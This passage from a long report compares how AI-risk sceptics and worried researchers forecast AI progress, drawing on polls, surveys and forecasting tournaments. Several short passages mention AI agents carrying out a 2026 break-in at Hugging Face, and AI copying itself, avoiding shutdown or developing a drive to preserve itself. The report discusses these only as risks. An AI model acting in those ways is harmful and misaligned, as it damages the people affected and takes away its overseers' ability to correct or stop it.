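Marcus, who had argued with LeCun over GPT-2, held the opposite combination of views. In a March 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that deep learning gives good rough results but can't be trusted where mistakes have serious consequences, and that more data and computing power would not fix this. He recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules, an approach Brooks later thought might be the next big thing.

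A year later he signed the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He explained why that month in a blog post, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, arguing that AI could be dangerous long before it reached human level. In his view, the danger depends heavily on how many people use a system and how much access it has to the world. A mediocre system that millions of people trust, and that can send messages or run code, might do a lot of damage.

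Because Marcus thinks language models are unreliable, he doubts that they will soon match people, and he worries about what will happen when companies connect them to everything. If he is wrong about speed, that doesn't make AI any safer. Models more capable than he expected would make some accidents less likely, but they would also be more useful to criminals.

Marcus has made several forecasts that one can check.

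| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (March 2022) | None | Failed, if it meant that progress was about to stall. Open as a claim about method. |
| GPT-4 will still invent facts and reason unreliably (December 2022) | GPT-4's release | Held. It did both when it appeared in March 2023. |
| OpenAI will release no GPT-5, or a disappointing one (early 2024) | End of 2024 | Held. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. |
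| AI will not manage eight of ten difficult tasks (bet with Miles Brundage, December 2024) | End of 2027 | Open. |
| AI will not manage three of five tasks (bet offered to Musk, May 2022) | 2029 | Open. Musk never accepted. |

People quote the first forecast most. Anyone who took the title literally in 2022 would have been badly surprised over the next four years, as systems built on deep learning learned to write software and hold long conversations. Marcus can reply that many current systems also run ordinary programs to check sums and search for facts, a mixture of the kind he recommended. That supports his claim about method, but not the impression that progress was about to stop.

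Marcus's complaints about particular mistakes are also out of date. In early 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT still struggled with easy word problems, even after an update that focused on mathematics, and added, "Maybe things will be different in another three years." Three years later the leading models could solve far harder problems. He had blamed the mistakes on a lack of world models. Better answers don't disprove that explanation, but easy word problems are no longer good evidence for it.

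Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet after Musk said he would be surprised if human-level AI had not arrived by 2029. The five tasks were to follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn written mathematical proofs into a computer-checkable form. Robots still cope poorly with unfamiliar kitchens, as Brooks's record suggests, but the other four tasks need only software, and success at any three of the five would be enough to prove Marcus wrong.

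Marcus's bet with Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is much safer for him. Three of its ten tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the ten, so it must do at least one of these three. A win for Marcus at the end of 2027 would show that AI cannot yet do nearly everything, but it would show little about how well he judged the speed of its progress.

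The break-in at Hugging Face supports Marcus's view of AI's dangers more than his view of its abilities. Systems that he does not regard as human-level AI harmed a company, as he had warned such systems could. But the break-in took competent planning, and someone who expected language models to stay as unreliable as they were in 2022 would not have expected it to succeed.

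## Polls of AI researchers on dates and on danger

Journalists often quoted Ng and LeCun as if they spoke for AI researchers in general. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He based it on a poll, which seemed to be evidence that Ng and LeCun did speak for the field.

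According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, people who have made significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni used the definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, which requires a mind to far outdo the most gifted people at almost everything, including scientific invention, good judgement and dealing with others. He then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

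| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

More than nine in ten therefore expected superintelligence after 2041 or not at all. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. But he had asked the fellows only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. He treated a forecast of slow progress as a denial of danger, and people who score AI's critics sometimes make the reverse mistake. The 20 fellows who answered "never" come closest to supporting him, because superintelligence can't threaten anyone if it never arrives. But even they could have worried about less capable AI, as Marcus does.

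### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell, who had argued with LeCun about the coffee-fetching robot, had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so by Etzioni's reasoning he was unworried. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that Bostrom would have counted as unworried too. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought surveys of researchers gave too little probability to late dates.

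Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell compared the problem to climate change, which most people would not ignore just because its worst effects were more than 25 years away. They also said Etzioni could have used the same answers to support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They answered the complaint that pessimists forget AI's benefits, such as fewer car accidents, by saying that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns is not forgetting about cheap electricity. Zuckerberg made much the same complaint the following year.

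Their most important point was that Bostrom had already asked researchers about danger. He had surveyed the 100 most-cited people in AI, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This is evidence about danger, which Etzioni's poll did not provide, but it does not show that the researchers expected extinction, because an outcome could be bad on balance and fall far short of that. They also claimed that Etzioni's results on dates were consistent with Bostrom's, which seems right, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of even human-level AI.

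Dafoe was not a neutral critic, since the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, described him as one of its research associates. But the main objection doesn't depend on his affiliation, because anyone can check it by reading the question.

In a short, friendly response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three of them agreed that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they differed on many details but that "time will tell". He did not defend the inference that a late date means no danger.

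His own view was closer to theirs than his headline suggested. Inverse, an online magazine, quotes him as saying that malevolent AI is reasonable to think about when looking 50 or 100 years or more ahead. He thought the matter was not urgent. That is a claim about priority, and like Ng's remark about Mars, it depends on such AI being far off.

By then, researchers had been answering direct questions about danger for decades. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's paper on their survey, cites a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973, when the field's machines could do very little. About half of those who answered a question on the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

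### Alexander's list of worried researchers

A year before Etzioni's article, Alexander complained in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that people kept quoting the same few sceptics. He was replying to three articles, including the Fusion interview with Ng and one by Naam that quoted Ng and LeCun among others. He listed eminent researchers on the other side, with Russell at the top.

His list is flawed for this question because it doesn't separate researchers who feared AI from those who only expected fast progress. To get on it, a researcher had to have made strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk from superintelligent AI. A singularity is a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow, and someone might expect that without fearing it. The roboticist Hans Moravec is on the list because he expected machines to match people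 by 2040 and surpass them by 2050, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Schmidhuber, who is also on the list, had called Russell's concerns reasonable, which is some evidence of worry, but two years later he told The Hindu that intelligent machines would have little reason to harm anyone.

Alexander mainly argued that the two camps disagreed less than the articles implied. In his view they differed over "when we should start preparing", not over when human-level AI would arrive. He cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Bostrom expected it later than that, as did Luke Muehlhauser, who was then leaving as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexander also looked at a collection of published forecasts and saw no sign that believers in AI risk gave earlier dates than sceptics.

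Alexander found much agreement even on preparation. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but that people still needed to think about it and "design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought the stakes justified some work even if the chance of disaster was small. Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and that neither wanted a panic or a ban on research.

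This was a fair correction in LeCun's case, but it doesn't apply to Ng or Brooks. Ng had said that year that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, and both men had put malevolent AI hundreds of years away, far later than the surveyed researchers expected human-level AI. For them, the date was a large part of the disagreement. The agreement about bans has also broken down since 2015, as many people worried about AI now want developers to slow down or pause.

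Alexander admitted that one serious disagreement remained, over whether AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for the step-by-step fixes that LeCun and Brooks counted on. This disagreement was about how fast AI would improve after reaching roughly human ability, not when it would reach that level.

### The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers since 2016 about how soon AI will advance and how dangerous it might be. In the first round, 352 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences replied, about 21% of those Grace contacted. They forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel.

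Alexander scored these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). For each milestone, he compared the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success with what had happened. By his count, the experts had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and by his dating it did. They expected AI to write simple sorting code in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had not yet done so when Alexander wrote. They were wrong about only one thing they had been 90% sure of, that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then.

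This counts against the idea that the field as a whole failed to see AI coming. But Alexander came to doubt how much skill the score reflected, because of the results when Grace repeated the exercise. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the rerun, which had almost identical questions and mostly new respondents. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median forecast and none later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

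AI had already reached some of the nine milestones before the 2022 survey. A program called Pluribus beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, and the judges scoring the survey counted that as success at poker. Respondents nevertheless expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. The question may have misled them, since it asked them to predict something that had already happened. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey closed. According to the judges, it reached five milestones at once, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

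Alexander suspects that many people asked for a date pick a length of time that sounds reasonable, such as about six years for a hard but possible task, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this, since the typical forecast moved by three years between the two surveys. It would not have moved if the experts had kept their original dates, and it would have moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. On this account, the 2016 respondents were lucky that so many tasks were achieved close to the dates they guessed out of habit.

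That explanation is plausible but doesn't settle the matter, because the poor score in 2022 came mostly from different people. Also, in 2023 nobody could yet say whether a forecast for the 2050s or 2060s was right. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics contest for students, in 2051, and to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066. Both dates now look far too late. A new count would have to include those misses, along with any tasks that the experts expected AI to be able to do by now but it still can't.

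The forecasts of human-level AI were even less stable. Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same question about every occupation, the median was 2138, 77 years later, even though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

In the same survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The median for an extremely good effect was 20%. Warnings about AI often include the argument that self-improving AI will set off an intelligence explosion. Half of the researchers thought this argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

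In the year of Etzioni's article, the AI researchers polled gave a median date for human-level AI that was 45 years away and a median chance of 5% for something like extinction. That chance is small but far from negligible, so as a group they did not fit Etzioni's assumption that experts who gave distant dates would see no threat.

In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted the field to give safety work more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% did. Its definition of AI safety included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", so a researcher who worried only about unreliable software could also want safety to have more priority.

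### How the answers changed

AI Impacts collected the answers for the fourth and latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, compares the results with those of earlier rounds.

| Survey round | Respondents | Machines better at every task (median date) | Every occupation automatable (median date) | Extinction-level outcome (median chance) |
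|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

"Extinction-level" here includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The 2016 question was worded slightly differently, so its 5% is only roughly comparable with the later figures.

In 2016 the median researcher thought that machines better than humans at every task were 45 years away. By 2024 the median estimate was 18 years. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The median estimate of danger stayed at 5% over that period, though it should have risen sharply if researchers' fears had depended mainly on dates.

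The median probability of an extinction-level outcome doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, while the predicted dates moved by only five years. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on how the question was worded. In 2024 the share was 51% across three versions of the question, so the median had only just reached 10%.

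Respondents disagreed far more than the averages suggest. Individual estimates in the 2023 data ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Many respondents were also both hopeful and worried. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. A newspaper could truthfully describe such a person as optimistic about AI or as worried about extinction.

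Researchers' forecasts have shifted towards earlier dates, but the dates themselves deserve little weight because they depend so much on the question. In 2024 the median answer to the question about occupations was still 2098, 56 years later than the median for the question about tasks. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions for the 2023 round and gets 2073 instead of the more widely reported 2047. By citing only one of the questions, someone could make it look as if researchers expect human-level AI soon or think it is far away.

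Only about 10% of the people whom AI Impacts emailed in 2024 replied, compared with 41% in Etzioni's poll. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws its sample from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the incidents of 2026.

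A researcher can easily think AI has a 10% chance of eventually causing extinction and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents called the use of AI to spread false information a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk.

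### Do researchers who expect AI late also fear it less?

Medians can't show whether the people who dismiss AI risk also expect slow progress, because the median date and the median risk may come from different people. Suppose half of a survey's respondents expect human-level AI in 2040 and half in 2080, and that half give a 2% chance of extinction and half give 20%. Everyone who says 2080 might also say 2%, which would suggest that expecting AI later makes people less worried. Or the 2080 group might be split evenly between 2% and 20%, which would suggest that the date makes no difference. The medians are the same in both cases, so one has to compare each person's two answers to tell them apart.

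*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compares individual answers, though its questions don't quite match this report's. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Forty-two per cent agreed that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and Field reports that this belief was highly correlated with others in the survey.

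This is weak evidence that people dismiss AI risk because they expect slow progress, since the statement combines a date with a judgement about priorities. A researcher who expects such AI in 50 years but wants to start preparing now would disagree with the statement, while one who expects it in 15 years but thinks that is too far off to plan for would agree. Anyone who agrees has already said that AI isn't worth worrying about, so we should expect them to play down the risk too.

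Field's results on "timelines" are also easy to misread, because Field asked when people *should* build artificial general intelligence, not when they expected it to arrive. Answers ranged from "never" to "as fast as possible", and those who wanted it soon tended to be less concerned about the danger. This is to be expected, since few people would hurry to build something they thought might kill them.

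Field found that opinions fall into two clusters. Some experts see future AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to agree that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Other experts see it as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. LeCun and Russell disagreed on this point, and neither man's argument depended on a date. The clusters therefore fit the idea that much of the disagreement is about what AI will be like, not how soon it will come.

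Field suggests that some sceptics haven't come across the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the respondents had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people, through a fellowship for work on AI safety.

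Although 42% of respondents thought general AI was too far away to worry about, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those shares add up to 119%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. A survey that asked only whether general AI was too far away to worry about would have missed their concern about catastrophic risks. They may have had nearer dangers in mind, such as criminals misusing existing AI.

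Neither Field's correlations nor the AI Impacts medians show whether the people who gave late dates also gave low risks. The best evidence from these surveys is indirect. Forecast dates moved a long way between 2022 and 2023, but the median risk did not change, and Field's two clusters differ mainly over whether people can control AI. Both findings suggest that late dates are not the main reason some researchers see little risk, but comparing each respondent's forecast date with their risk estimate would give much better evidence.

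### How typical the famous dismissers were

Among the best-known people who dismissed AI risk, Ng and Brooks expected human-level AI later than most researchers did, while LeCun expected it sooner. Ng's prediction of hundreds or thousands of years and Brooks's of centuries were far beyond the 2061 that researchers gave in 2016 when asked about tasks, but closer to the 2138 they gave when asked about occupations. In October 2024 LeCun thought human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade". Two months later, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey said 2042.

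The famous dismissers are further from the median researcher on danger than on dates. LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, and Ng's worked example came to one in ten million over a century. The median researcher said 5% in 2023 and 10% a year later. But roughly half of the 2024 respondents gave less than 10%, and 43% of Field's sample agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. The dismissers are therefore extreme in their certainty, but many researchers share their belief that the risks are exaggerated.

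Among AI researchers, people who dismissed AI risk have the least support for the claim that safety research can wait. By 2024, 72% of survey respondents wanted more safety research. Ng had himself asked the American government to fund it in 2023, and LeCun had called for precautions as early as 2015.

The median views in the 2016 survey were more moderate than Ng's or Musk's. When researchers were asked about tasks, their median forecast was that human-level AI was about 45 years away. Their median estimates also made it more likely to be good for people than bad, with a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction.

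## Forecasting contests that recorded both accuracy and concern

A few forecasting contests have scored the AI forecasts of people who had also said how dangerous they thought AI was. In principle, such a contest can show directly whether worried people forecast AI better than unworried ones. The AI Impacts surveys collect researchers' predicted dates and their fears about AI, but don't score each person's forecasts.

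### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but other published accounts count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

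Participants answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century, and gave written reasons for their answers. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which makes the tournament a good test of who foresaw the AI boom.

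By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
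| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance, but the superforecasters were much more surprised. They had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, while the experts had expected it in 2030.

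The superforecasters were also less worried. Their median estimates were a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by then. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%. So the less worried group was also further off in its forecasts of AI progress, which fits the track-record argument.

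The four results are weaker evidence than they seem because they are not independent. All four came from the rapid improvement of language models, and two are about mathematics. Someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four wrong for that reason.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far gives "limited evidence" about whose long-term risk estimates to trust.

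### Why the two findings do not conflict

The experts forecast AI more accurately and were more worried, yet accuracy had no significant correlation with worry. Both findings can be true because they are based on different questions and different comparisons between people.

The correlation is based on questions from several fields, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Only four of the 38 results are about AI. On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

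The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Progress met the experts' expectations only in AI. Two fields are too few to establish a pattern, but perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in whatever they study. If so, some of the experts' advantage on AI came from a general optimism about technology that happened to be correct for AI.

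Expecting little to happen also improved a forecaster's overall score. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or things that change slowly. Anyone who usually expects the world to stay much as it is would have done well on those questions and badly on AI. People worried about AI could therefore have predicted its progress more accurately than others and lost that advantage on the other questions.

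The tournament's near-zero correlation is good evidence against a strong link between general forecasting skill and worry about the future, but a weak link could easily have gone undetected. Even with all 169 people included, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 or more to count as significant by the usual standard.

The comparison of experts with superforecasters has a different problem, which is that the groups differ in expertise as well as in worry. An AI researcher may have given MATH a higher chance because she had read the latest papers, not because she feared extinction. Some invented numbers show how far this could mislead. Suppose there are 100 experts, of whom 60 are worried, and 100 superforecasters, of whom 10 are worried. Every expert gives a coming AI result a 25% chance and every superforecaster gives it 10%, whether worried or not. The averages are then

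worried: (60 × 25% + 10 × 10%) ÷ 70 ≈ 23%

unworried: (40 × 25% + 90 × 10%) ÷ 130 ≈ 15%.

In this example, the worried people look like better forecasters even though worry makes no difference within either group. Checking for this requires comparing worried experts with unworried experts, and worried superforecasters with unworried ones, on the AI questions alone. The institute's summary doesn't include that comparison.

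The organisers' way of finding experts produced a mixed group whose median forecast is a poor guide to what the average AI researcher believed in 2022. According to the 2023 report on the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That movement has discussed AI risk for years, so its members are likely to be more worried than other experts and to follow AI more closely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experts as including well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists who study existential risk at think tanks.

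Some superforecasters fit the popular picture of the AI sceptic. Peter McCluskey, who took part, wrote afterwards that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent advances in AI were "mostly hype". People who thought that in 2022 forecast progress badly, but it doesn't follow that this was why they were calm about extinction.

### Whether the sceptics expected AI later

Participants in the tournament estimated the chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI existed. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the experts at 9%, so the superforecasters, who were less worried, expected such AI later, or at least thought an early date much less likely.

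The organisers also asked superforecasters to suppose that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 then rose more than fourfold, from about 0.2% to 1%, so the date clearly affected their level of concern. But 1% is still a third of what the AI experts gave without any such assumption, so the date was not the only reason the superforecasters were less concerned.

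In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller project to look for the other reasons. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute held it because some readers suspected that the tournament's participants had never properly engaged with each other's case. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament had not materially changed either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

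It recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of this group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

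An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to human-level AI but leaves out physical work.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
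|---|---|---|
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first two rows show that the groups did not disagree about whether powerful AI would come this century. The sceptics thought it very slightly more likely than the concerned participants did. If only powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of how dangerous each group thought it would be once it existed:

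sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%.

Medians don't combine exactly this way, but no correction for arrival by 2100 would close a gap of about 170-fold. Most sceptics who put extinction-level catastrophe at about one in a thousand did not think AI would stay weak all century.

But a 2100 deadline leaves room for large disagreements about timing. Two people can both be 90% sure of powerful AI by then while one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2085, and an AI that arrives in 2085 has only fifteen years to cause a catastrophe before the question closes. The last row of the table also shows a huge disagreement about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues identify several main sources of disagreement, including how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant domain. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that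 a long tail of tasks would still need people.

The sceptics did forecast slow change, but mostly at a later stage than the one people usually argue about. They expected machines to outdo people at most mental work this century, but expected centuries to pass before machines ran the world. Four years of fast progress in language models is a weak test of that forecast. The date 2450 is also partly a forecast about human choices, because people might build very capable machines and keep them from power.

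The groups' other disagreements had little to do with speed. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements stemmed from different starting points. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, such as large mammals on most continents.

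The collaboration changed few minds. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the reaction of policymakers and the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. People can evidently lower their estimate of the danger without changing how fast they expect AI to improve.

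"Sceptic" is also a misleading label for some of these people. The group did not dismiss AI risk the way LeCun did with "complete B.S." One member said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and the group gave a 30% chance of severe harm over the next thousand years, which could mean extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being. They disagreed with the concerned group far more about this century than about the long run.

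### How much progress should change anyone's mind about danger

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidate questions. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely an AI catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much they should expect the two sides' disagreement to shrink once the result was known.

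The question expected to narrow the two groups' disagreement most was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if it did, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but took demonstrations seriously, while the concerned would worry less if it didn't, because several more years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. But learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

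Rosenberg and colleagues say that near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities "did not seem like strong cruxes". This complicates the track-record argument, because people on both sides thought that learning how capable AI had become by 2030 would tell them little about whether it would kill everyone by 2100.

They may have misjudged what would change their minds, since many of the estimates took about ten minutes each and people are not necessarily good at predicting what will persuade them. The 5% is also an average over possible results, so an unlikely but alarming result could change their minds much more. To illustrate a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1%. If an event with a 20% chance happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, which is still far below the concerned group's. If it doesn't happen, the estimate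 falls to 0.4%.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is closer than any benchmark score to what the sceptics said would change their views, because it showed AI agents doing harm outside a test. But it did not show them copying themselves and resisting shutdown, which is what the participants were asked about. The results show that a careful forecaster can be confident that powerful AI is coming and still think that catastrophe is very unlikely. They can't show what most sceptics believe, because each side had eleven people, chosen because they disagreed strongly.

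### What 421 mostly worried forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran its survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The survey asked how AI would do by the end of 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions.

The survey's respondents were not typical of AI researchers or of the public. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they advertised the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, reports that three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Half expected such AI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Epoch AI describes human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but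 Binksmith and colleagues' wording of the question on dates covers only "every cognitive task", which doesn't require robots.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
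| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

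These forecasts were good on the whole. The respondents correctly expected large improvements on all five tests. Many also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Those ranges contained it about 81% of the time on average across the five tests, but only 58% of the time on revenue.

The near-perfect median for FrontierMath is partly luck, because people who answered early and late made errors in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024, while the survey was still open, and claimed a score of about 24%. People who had answered before the announcement gave a median about 30 percentage points too low, which OpenAI's claimed score already exceeded. People who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high.

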